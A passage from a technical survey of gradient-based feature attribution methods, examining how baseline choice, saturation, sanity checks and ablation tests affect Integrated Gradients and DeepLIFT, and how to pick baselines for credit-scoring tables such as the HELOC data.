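| Random noise | Some pixels match their baseline value by chance |
| An average over many noise images | Someone has to choose the distribution of the noise |

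Averaging does not fully remove the blind spot either. In a linear model, a pixel with weight w scores w(x − x′), and averaging this over many baselines gives w times the pixel's difference from the average baseline value. A pixel of average brightness then scores zero, as a black pixel does with a black baseline. The effect should be weaker in deep networks, which are not linear. But *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that averaging over training images often gives too much credit to irrelevant background.

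The measured gains from changing the baseline vary. Goh and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, replaced the most highly attributed regions with noise, and measured how much of the network's score remained, so lower is better. Changing the baseline from black to one noise image lowered this measure from 23.6 to 21.5 on one network, and using five noise images gave no further gain. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared attribution maps with regions that people had marked. With two random baselines instead of a black one, agreement rose from 0.655 to 0.689 on ordinary photographs but fell from 0.833 to 0.791 on images of the retina. This may be because retinal photographs have a black surround, which correctly receives no attribution when the baseline is black.

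These results, and the large gains from noise baselines that Kavak and Wachinger found in 2026, make a black baseline a poor default for ordinary photographs. But Goh and colleagues note that black images and random noise are both unlike anything the networks saw in training. They suspect that a baseline shared by all inputs cannot also stay close to the data.

### Noise from the path

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, including the stretch where the output is flat, and the gradients there can be large. Suppose a logit has levelled off along the path but still rises with one pixel and falls equally fast with another. As both pixels brighten by the same amount, the logit stays constant, but one pixel gets a positive score and the other gets an equal negative score.

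Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on 2,500 photographs. They cut each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed separate scores for the two parts. By completeness, the later scores add up to only a tenth of the total change. Their absolute values, however, were larger than those of the earlier scores:

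| Network | Average position of the cut on the path | Size of later scores relative to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

The full map therefore resembled the later scores more than the earlier ones. On Inception-v3, its cosine similarity was 0.88 with the later scores and 0.63 with the earlier ones, where 1 means that two maps have the same proportions.

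Miglani and colleagues propose dropping the later part of the path. Scores from the earlier part alone did better than scores from the full path in an ablation test, which compared the effects of blanking out the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. But these scores explain the network's output for a faded copy of the photograph, at 28% of full strength on average for Inception-v3. The paper's other suggestion, to plot the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total, is safer.

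The paper also gives a reason to explain the probability instead of the logit. The softmax multiplies the logit's gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so most of the noise from the flat stretch disappears. The DeepLIFT paper recommends the logit for other reasons, and a user of Integrated Gradients has to weigh these reasons against each other.

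Kapishnikov and colleagues trace the noise to the shape of the function around the path. Almost every point on the path is very close to images that the network scores much higher or much lower, so the gradient is steep even where the output hardly changes along the path. They tested for the resulting errors by computing attributions around a triangle, from a photograph through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero because the path ends where it began. Over 10,000 triangles, the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of their method, Guided Integrated Gradients.

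However, this test penalizes feature interactions as well as noise, because both can produce a nonzero score. For the smooth function x1·x2 and the triangle from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a total of −1/2 and x2 a total of +1/2 only because the features interact.

Goh and colleagues offer another explanation, that the specks on a map may accurately reflect the network's gradients. The deeper a network is, the more its gradients fluctuate between neighbouring inputs, until they look like white noise. Researchers have kept designing paths that avoid flat regions, such as the one in *IG2* (2024). Networks for tabular data are usually much shallower, which should reduce the fluctuation, but two features can still receive large opposite scores in a flat region.

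### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change in both tests.

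When the group randomized the network's weights, plain gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation barely changed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the group randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the group kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The scores did depend on what the network had learned, but an analyst looking at the picture could have missed the change.

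The outline remains visible because the method multiplies by the input. Suppose a plain white digit covers a fifth of a black image, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The two maps have a rank correlation of about zero if we keep the signs, but about 0.98 if we ignore them, because both maps are zero on the same four fifths of the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect without random weights. Its gradient × input maps for different output classes all clearly show the 3 in the input image.

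One can reply that the digit should stay visible, because a background equal to the baseline contributes nothing to the output of any network, trained or random. A correct explanation of a random network would therefore also leave the background blank. *GANMEX* likewise attributes the surviving maps to the common use of one uniform baseline. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomized.

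Passing the test also proves little, because a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test as a check to run before using a method, and researchers still apply it that way. For instance, *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses it to show that a new method depends on the model's weights.

Sixt and colleagues ran a broader version of the test, comparing DeepLIFT with seven other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They used 200 images for each of three networks. Only DeepLIFT's maps depended properly on the later layers. Most of the other methods gave almost the same map for the correct class and a random one.

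Several of these methods fail because they pass back only positive contributions. Suppose two units share credit so that at each layer the scores (a, b) become (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, a starting score of (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (14, 13) and one of (0, 1) for "dog" becomes (13, 14), so the two maps are practically the same. DeepLIFT also passes back negative contributions and lets credit change sign at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange between positive and negative contributions, DeepLIFT failed like the others. Their theory predicts that information is lost faster in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones, so DeepLIFT's advantage over these methods should hold on tabular networks too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP maps change when the weights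 are randomized.

### Small input changes that alter the map

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) found that small changes to an image can alter its attribution map without changing the predicted class. People can exploit this weakness to produce misleading explanations.

The cause is that two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. Consider the following output, with the angle in radians and a baseline of (0, 0):

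F = 0.001 · sin(1000(x1 − x2))

At (1, 1) the output is 0. The two gradients are 1 and −1 all along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and −1. At (1.00314, 1) the output is still about 0, but the gradients change sign along the path and average out, so both scores are about 0. A 0.3% change in one feature has eliminated both scores, even though this function's output never exceeds 0.001. Averaging along a path smooths out some fluctuations of the gradient, but it does not prevent this instability.

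Random changes also produce the effect in trained networks. Miglani and colleagues added noise of at most 0.05 to each value of a normalized photograph, drew ten samples, and kept the largest change in the attribution map. This change averaged 57% of the original map's magnitude for Inception-v3, 71% for VGG-19 and 81% for ResNet-50. These figures come from comparing the maps pixel by pixel, so the highlighted region could have stayed roughly in place while the specks within it moved.

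*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds one bright pixel to the corner of test images that the network had to classify by shape. The paper illustrates the results for four methods, including Integrated Gradients, and several of the four moved credit to that pixel. The paper treats this as an error because the network never learned to use the pixel. But an untrained connection can still have a nonzero weight, in which case a bright pixel affects the output and should get some credit.

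One remedy is to train the network for stable attribution scores, as Chen, Wu and colleagues do. Lin, Covert and Lee note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that most work on robustness had dealt with gradient-based methods, and they study methods that remove features instead. A simple check for a loan network is to change an applicant's income by a few dollars and recompute the attribution scores.

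### Questions that the scores cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It concerns whether someone who sees only a feature's attributions can tell how the network would respond if that feature changed, for example whether raising it would increase the output or leave it the same.

The problem occurs even with one feature. Suppose its baseline is 0 and its value is 3. One model outputs x/3, and another outputs x up to x = 2 and 4 − x beyond that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, so the direction of the change can't be determined from the score. The example relies only on completeness, so it applies to both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

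The theorem makes this general under four premises:

- The method is complete, whether it uses one baseline or an average over several.
- The method is linear in a narrow sense. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The question concerns an interval around the feature's current value, the feature can vary continuously there, and at least some of the baseline values lie outside the interval.
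- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any way the question allows inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last premise for piecewise linear behaviour. The theorem then implies that, for any two kinds of behaviour inside the interval, no test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of error rates than a coin flip. This is a worst-case result, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class. The scores could still be useful for a typical trained network.

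The theorem concerns what one can infer from Integrated Gradients scores, and Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties.

Several questions escape it:

- If the model is known to be linear, the scores do reveal how it responds to each feature.
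- For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Complete and linear methods still fail at this, because their scores also depend on what the model does near a distant baseline.
- Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features and a model whose output changes at a limited rate. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms.
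- The theorem also leaves untouched the question that the methods were built to answer, which is how to divide the change in output between baseline and input.

To test whether trained networks are as bad as the worst case, the group used five tabular data sets, including one of credit applications, and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 examples per network. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction or size of the change in the network's output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks were simpler, but no method worked well on images.

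The experiments used only 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, which may have added some error. But more steps would not fix the main problem, since the exact score in the one-feature example is just as uninformative. The result matters for lending because applicants ask this kind of question when they want to know how to get approved.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, as the paper defines those terms. The proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. The theorem therefore concerns whether a ranking holds when the model changes, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study what can be inferred from the scores about a single model.

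### Tests that mask pixels

Many comparisons of attribution methods, including some of those above, use ablation tests. These tests either replace the highest-scoring pixels first (deletion) or start from an empty image and restore those pixels first (insertion). Both produce unnatural images, which is why the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients questions such tests.

Deletion test results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement.

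They prove that this happens even for a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two methods that mask parts of the input give the best possible rankings. If it adds random noise instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it give the best rankings. The results differ because each test measures a different effect and favors the methods that measure the same effect. In the earlier investment example, setting each investment to zero makes A look more important, while adding a dollar to each makes B look more important.

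Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike natural ones, so the test mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. The fills that Picard and colleagues tried either left information in the image or made it unnatural, and filling the holes with plausible content from another network did not solve the problem. They propose filling the holes with an image optimized to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which improves the trade-off without removing it. Until researchers agree on a fill, deletion rankings, including those that favour noise baselines for Integrated Gradients, will depend partly on which fill the test uses.

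Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 as a different way to deal with unnatural images. They remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The new network has seen such images in training, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. They compare this fall with the one caused by removing random pixels.

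According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients performed about as poorly as guided backpropagation, and both were worse than a random ranking. Removing the pixels that either method ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random.

Sixt and colleagues object that ROAR cannot distinguish between these two methods, even though only Integrated Gradients depends properly on the later layers. Retraining also takes a lot of computation for large image networks, but much less for a small credit network.

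A deeper problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that made the prediction. Suppose a network uses one of two pixels that carry the same information. A correct explanation credits that pixel, but after its removal a new network can learn to use the other one and be just as accurate. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the highest-scoring pixels trace the outline of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognize. Random removal leaves no such shape, so a method could do worse than random because it found the object. The ROAR result is therefore good evidence against using Integrated Gradients to select the pixels that a classifier needs, but much weaker evidence against using it to explain a particular network's prediction.

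## Choosing a baseline for a row of financial data

None of the failures on photographs rules out using DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients on loan applications. Both methods need only a network, an input and a baseline, so if they can divide an image network's class score among pixels, they should be able to divide a risk score among columns. This argument for transferring them to financial tables rests on four premises:

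- A meaningful baseline exists.
- The network behaves sensibly at the points between the baseline and the applicant.
- The method applies to the columns and layers in use.
- Someone can check the scores.

For photographs, a black image meets the first premise fairly well, although black pixels then get zero attribution even if they affect the prediction. Tabular data has no equally natural baseline.

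### What zero means in a table

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend zero as the baseline for images. They argue that people describe a picture by comparing it with an all-black one, just as they measure a car's speed against the stationary road. Zero also suits images because all pixels share one scale, on which zero means no light. But an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, so a zero input does not mean a zero output.

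In a table, zero can mean something different in every column. One example is the HELOC dataset, which FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released in December 2017 for a competition on explainable models. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, the data come from real, anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against their homes, for amounts between $5,000 and $150,000. The task is to predict whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the 24 months after opening the account, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The dataset has 10,459 applicants with 23 features each, and 52.2% of them had this bad outcome, according to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021).

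Zero is the best possible value for the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, but the worst for the number of months since the last late payment. A baseline of all zeros would describe someone who has no credit accounts but was late with a payment this month.

The data also use negative numbers as codes: −9 for no record, −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 for "condition not met". *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) compares repayment rates and concludes that −7 most likely means no late payment in the past seven years in one column and an inquiry within the past seven days in another. It therefore replaces the code with 84 months in the first column and 0 months in the second. It also drops 588 rows that contain only −9, which leaves 9,871. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) has the same number of rows but treats all three codes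 as missing values. An analyst therefore has to decide what the codes mean in several columns before choosing a baseline for them.

Categorical columns cause a similar problem. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a column codes four account types as 0 to 3, zero is one of the types rather than the absence of a type.

Scaling also changes what zero means. Analysts often standardize a column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes zero the average. If they rescale the column to run from 0 to 1, zero is the smallest value in the data. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) uses a zero vector as its baseline for medical tables, so the meaning of its scores depends on the scaling.

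The problem also arises outside finance. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with three variables. In the original units, the three variables are never all zero at once. After standardization, all zeros represents the average state, which may not occur either.

### How the baseline can reverse the main reason

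In the toy risk network, the applicant with three inquiries and two missed payments has a risk score of 3. Integrated Gradients divides it as follows:

| Baseline (inquiries, missed payments) | Baseline's risk score | Score for inquiries | Score for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Compared with someone who has no inquiries but also missed two payments, the applicant's risk is higher only because of the inquiries. Compared with someone who also has three inquiries but missed no payments, the risk is higher only because of the missed payments. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients for the last three baselines, so switching methods does not help. All the scores satisfy completeness and are correct for their baselines.

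The last two baselines both have a risk score of 1, so choosing the baseline's output is not enough to determine the main reason.

### The Capital One study

In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) examined this problem on the HELOC data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 17 and 5 ReLUs and a sigmoid output, and held out a third of the data to test it. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random variations of one applicant's data.

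To judge the explanations, the researchers compared them with a logistic regression they trained, whose logit is a weighted sum of the features. They treated the size of each weight as the accepted importance of its feature, reasoning that lenders use such models widely and regulators accept them. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they used a baseline to which the network gives a probability of about 0.5.

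Integrated Gradients found all seven of the regression's most important features, DeepLIFT found six and LIME found two. Seven features picked at random from the 23 would include about two of them on average, so LIME did no better than chance on this measure. The probability of finding all seven by chance is about 1 in 245,000. But the order of the features differed between the methods, and LIME's scores were closer to the regression weights on the study's two measures of distance, which the group attributes to the skew in LIME's scores.

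The group then recomputed each applicant's scores with many baselines from three sets. For the first set, they drew each feature at random between its lowest and highest values in the data. The second set contained baselines on the decision boundary, where both outcomes have a probability of about 0.5. The third contained only the ten boundary baselines closest to the applicant.

| Baselines | Integrated Gradients: entropy | Integrated Gradients: standard deviation | DeepLIFT: entropy | DeepLIFT: standard deviation |
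|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| On the boundary | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| Ten closest on the boundary | 0.192 | 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.000 |

A lower standard deviation means that the scores vary less from one baseline to another. The entropy measure treats a feature's scores under K baselines as probabilities, and it is highest, at ln(K)/K, when the scores are all equal. For ten baselines, this maximum is 0.230. DeepLIFT's entropy was also 0.230, so its scores were practically the same with all ten. Because the maximum depends on K, entropies are comparable only between sets of baselines of the same size.

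Modarres and colleagues conclude that changing the baseline can affect an explanation as much as changing the applicant's profile, which is a serious problem for a lender. They also conclude that similar boundary candidates reduce the uncertainty. This reduction doesn't show that the scores are useful, because similar baselines will produce similar scores either way, and a single fixed baseline would give a standard deviation of zero. Because of rounding, the fall from 0.002 to 0.001 could also be anything from almost no change to a fivefold reduction.

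Finally, the group compared three records that might serve as a baseline:

| | On the boundary | Average applicant | No credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability of a bad outcome | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years of credit history | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Credit accounts | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| Accounts with a balance | 78% | 67% | not applicable |
| Inquiries in the last six months | 2 | 1 | 0 |

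The average applicant and the newcomer are easy to understand, but the network rates both as high risk. If it gives a refused applicant a probability of 0.80, the scores add up to 0.30 with the boundary baseline, 0.21 with the average applicant and −0.20 with the newcomer. The scores with the newcomer baseline explain why the applicant is safer than someone without a credit history, but a refused applicant wants to know why they were refused. The boundary record avoids this problem, but the group notes that it has no significance in lending. A customer would struggle to understand it because it has more inquiries and more accounts with balances than the average applicant, yet a lower risk.

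### Whether logistic regression is a fair standard

The network and the logistic regression both classified 73% of the held-out applicants correctly, so the hidden layers brought no measurable gain in accuracy, possibly because the network had learned something close to a weighted sum. For a linear logit, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both reduce to each weight times the feature's difference from the baseline, which makes it easy for them to agree with a regression. If so, that agreement would be weak evidence of how the methods perform on networks whose nonlinearity matters.

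The regression and the network could use different features even though they are equally accurate. Each misclassifies 27% of applicants, so they could disagree on as many as 54%. Some HELOC columns are also near duplicates, such as the number of inquiries in the last six months with and without the last seven days. The regression could put most of its weight on one of these while the network relied on the other. A correct explanation of the network would then differ from the regression's weights.

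Regression weights and attributions also measure different things. A regression weight is the same for every applicant, but an attribution depends on how far the applicant is from the baseline. Modarres and colleagues could have avoided some of this uncertainty by also applying the methods to the regression itself, where the correct contribution for each applicant is known.

The study did check that the regression's top features carry a lot of information about repayment, which supports the regression as a description of the data but not of the network. The study leaves open whether the remaining disagreements come from interactions the network learned or from errors in the attributions. It is therefore good evidence that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can pick out plausible credit features, but weak evidence that they describe a network correctly.

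### Six kinds of baseline on five data sets

Haug and colleagues compared baselines without relying on a second model. They used five tabular data sets:

| Data | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Movements recorded by a waist-worn sensor | 10,299 | 561 |
| Card transactions, some fraudulent | 50,000 | 30 |
| Crime in US communities | 1,993 | 100 |
| Spam and genuine emails | 4,601 | 57 |
| Defendants' risk of reoffending | 7,214 | 11 |

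They applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to networks with one hidden layer. They applied KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, to a different kind of classifier. For each baseline, they ran an ablation test that replaced features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

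Haug and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of baseline. They did not test the neutral baseline, which lies on the decision boundary, because no open-source code for it was available. The other six were:

- a constant, such as zero;
- the row in the data that differs most from the input (maximum distance);
- a blurred copy of the input, which mixes each feature with its neighbours in the table;
- the input plus random noise from a bell curve (Gaussian);
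- random values drawn evenly from each feature's range (uniform);
- the expected value over a sample of training rows (expectation).

The maximum distance and uniform baselines often did little or no better than a random one. The other four usually did well, though none was best in every case. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. A uniform draw can produce combinations of values that no real row contains, and the most distant row may be an outlier. But earlier researchers had found the uniform baseline competitive on images.

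The group standardized the continuous columns, so the constant baseline, zero, was their average. Its good result therefore does not show that zero is a good baseline in general. Blurring has no obvious meaning for columns in an arbitrary order, so the group averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random orders. The blurred baseline then performed almost identically to the constant one.

The success of the Gaussian baseline also needs careful interpretation. The baseline is centred on the input, so attributions computed with it measure the effect of small random changes rather than differences from other people. The test also adds random noise, and Picard and colleagues showed that such tests favour methods that measure sensitivity to noise.

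The card transactions were the most relevant data set for lenders but the least useful for comparing baselines, because all baselines did equally well on them. Of these transactions, 99.8% belonged to one class. The features were also artificial combinations of the original transaction details, and a few of them held much of the information, so removing those few would damage the predictions under almost any ranking.

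Results on another financial data set were less favourable to simple baselines. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2021) proposes learning a baseline value for each feature. On the South German Credit data, the Shapley values from these learned baselines resembled those from methods that vary the baseline, while zero and average baselines usually gave conflicting results. This agreement does not prove the methods right, but a lender could not assume that an average baseline would give the same reasons as the alternatives.

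### What the scores explain under each baseline

An ablation test cannot show which of two baselines is better when each is used to answer a different question. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the baseline as part of the question. For example, to explain why a program graded an essay B+, they would compare it with essays graded A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays.

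| Baseline | What the scores explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average record | Why the applicant's score differs from that of a typical record | There may be no such person |
| Record on the decision boundary | Why the applicant is above or below the cut-off | Many different records lie on the boundary |
| Approved applicants | Why the applicant looks riskier than people who were successful | Reasons can differ from one comparison to the next |
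| Similar applicants | Why the applicant differs from others in the same position | Features that they share score zero |

The **average applicant** is a simple baseline, and for standardized columns it is a row of zeros. But the average record can describe an unusual customer. In the Capital One study, the network gave it a 59% probability of a bad outcome, although only 52% of applicants had one. A refused applicant with exactly average income will also get a score of zero for income, even if nearly everyone the lender approves earns more.

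*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo et al., 2020) proposes a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model's output equals the cut-off at which the decision changes. Many records have that output, so the paper adds a fairness condition to choose among them. For a network with a single layer, its algorithm starts with the lowest-risk value of every feature, then moves all features towards higher risk by equal percentiles until the output reaches the cut-off. The output changes continuously from its lowest to its highest value, so it must reach the cut-off at some point.

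With hidden layers, the algorithm works backwards through the network and produces many baselines. The Capital One network would need 17 × 5 = 85, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The group tested the method on records of credit card customers, using a sample of about 300 because ROAR's retraining and the Shapley values took so much computation. In the ROAR test, the boundary baseline did best on these data. On simulated data, averaging over baselines from the data did better.

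The baseline must be set at the cut-off the lender actually uses. Merrick and Taly explain why a loan applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.28 was rejected, assuming that the lender accepts only the safest 15% of applications. With a baseline whose predicted probability is 0.5, this applicant's scores would add up to −0.22 and explain why the applicant was comparatively safe. Izzo and colleagues' definition allows any cut-off, but they used 0.5 in their experiments.

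*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the point on the decision boundary closest to the input, provided it lies within the range of the data. The algorithm finds boundary points by starting at a data point and repeatedly stepping towards a random example of the class that the network currently considers less likely. The steps get smaller as the output approaches 0.5. The user then selects the boundary point closest to the input from those found.

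The group gives two reasons for choosing the closest point. The path from a distant point may cross the boundary several times, mixing gradients from unrelated parts of the network. The closest point should also make all scores positive. They tested this only with Integrated Gradients and only on synthetic data.

The positive scores come at a price. For a linear score with weights w and cut-off c, the closest boundary point gives feature i an attribution of

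ai = (F(x) − c) · wi² / Σj wj²

The feature values affect only the total, so every refused applicant gets the same ranking of reasons. Suppose the lender in the toy example refuses anyone with a risk score above 2. The applicant with three inquiries and two missed payments gets a score of 0.5 for each feature, and so does an applicant with four inquiries and one missed payment.

Which boundary point is closest also depends on the units. If the lender doubled every number in the missed-payments column and halved that column's weight, the network's outputs would stay the same, but the scores would become 0.8 and 0.2. The closest boundary point is useful for finding a small change that would alter the decision, but it doesn't explain well how one applicant's record differs from another's.

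Merrick and Taly compared an applicant whose predicted default probability was 0.28 with all applicants, then with only the approved ones. They used Shapley values and a model built from decision trees, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT depend on the comparison group in the same way.

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability of default | 0.14 | 0.05 |
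| Score for recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Score for debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Score for credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Score for income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts were the main reason in both cases. The comparison with accepted applicants shows that debt, credit score and income also played a part, although the comparison with all applicants suggests that they didn't.

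In another credit example, the most important feature changed with the comparison group. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained the prediction for a borrower who later defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature when the borrower was compared with all customers or with those who repaid. When the borrower was compared with other defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments over 90 days late and the share of available credit in use, and the score for credit use changed sign.

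Woźnica and colleagues prefer the comparison with defaulters because they know this borrower defaulted. A lender deciding on an application does not yet know whether the borrower will default, so this comparison is better suited to reviewing the model later than to explaining the original decision.

The explanation also depends on how strong the comparison group is. The same paper gives the example of a goalkeeper with a reflex rating of 82 in a model of footballers' market values. The rating raises his predicted value compared with all players or all goalkeepers, but lowers it compared with the best goalkeepers. Similarly, a refused applicant could get different reasons when compared with a lender's safest customers than when compared with people it only just approved.

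**Similar applicants.** *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends comparing a customer who has new accounts and no mortgage with others in a similar financial position. The average customer is more likely to have older accounts and own a home, so comparing this customer with the average may give them less to act on.

In a medical example, Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP to explain a network that predicted whether people would die within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, the explanation emphasized his age and sex. When they compared him only with older men, sex no longer had any effect and age mattered less. Physical activity mattered much more, because he was more active than most men his age. They suggest forming such groups automatically by clustering people on meaningful features that nobody can change.

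In an ablation test, baselines from the matching group did much better than those from the general population. But the test replaced features with the average for older men, so it favoured scores that measured differences from that group. The result confirms that the scores measured those differences, but it doesn't show that older men were the right comparison group.

In lending, matching on characteristics that people cannot change has the serious drawback of hiding how much the network relies on them. If a lender compared women only with other women, for example, sex would always score zero.

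### Using many baselines, and newer proposals

Comparing an applicant with approved or similar applicants usually means averaging the scores over many baselines. The average can hide large positive and negative scores that cancel out. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score close to zero because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. Yet it had the largest score in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They propose clustering the comparisons that give similar scores and reporting an average for each cluster.

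A small sample of baselines also leaves uncertainty. For N random baselines, Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval for a feature's average score as

average ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the scores) / √N

With 100 baselines, the interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 rentals. A lender that gives an applicant reasons based on 100 random customers should check whether another 100 would give the same reasons.

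Recent work continues to replace single baselines with sets or distributions. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such proposals, including Shapley Integrated Gradients, which selects a set of baselines by proportional sampling to approximate Shapley values more closely. FRInGe itself applies Integrated Gradients in a space of probability distributions. These methods depend less on one arbitrary record, but someone still has to choose the population or distribution.

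*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore proposes that studies report the baseline along with the other assumptions behind their scores. Higgs and colleagues see an advantage in having to choose a baseline explicitly, because the choice makes clear which question the scores are being used to answer. A financial table can have a meaningful baseline once the lender has decided on that question, which can't be determined from the network or the data.

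## Table columns and network designs that strain the methods

A good baseline gives the comparison a starting point, but for the methods to transfer to tables, the network must also produce sensible outputs for inputs between the baseline and the applicant, and the method must suit the columns and layers in use. Photographs meet the first condition fairly well, since the midpoint between a black image and a photograph of a dog is a dark photograph of a dog. Tables contain categories, codes and ratios that have no such midpoint. Many of the models now used to score tabular data also contain layers that DeepLIFT has no rules for, or have no layers at all.

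### Categories on a straight path

Suppose a table records employment in two one-hot columns, meaning that exactly one of them is 1. Column e is 1 for employed applicants and s is 1 for self-employed ones. A third column, d, is 1 if the applicant has another loan. A network computes the risk score

F = s + 1.5 · ReLU(d − |e − s|)

The network can compute |e − s| with two more ReLUs. For every real applicant, |e − s| is 1 and d is at most 1, so the outer ReLU outputs 0. The other loan therefore never affects the score, which is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for employed ones.

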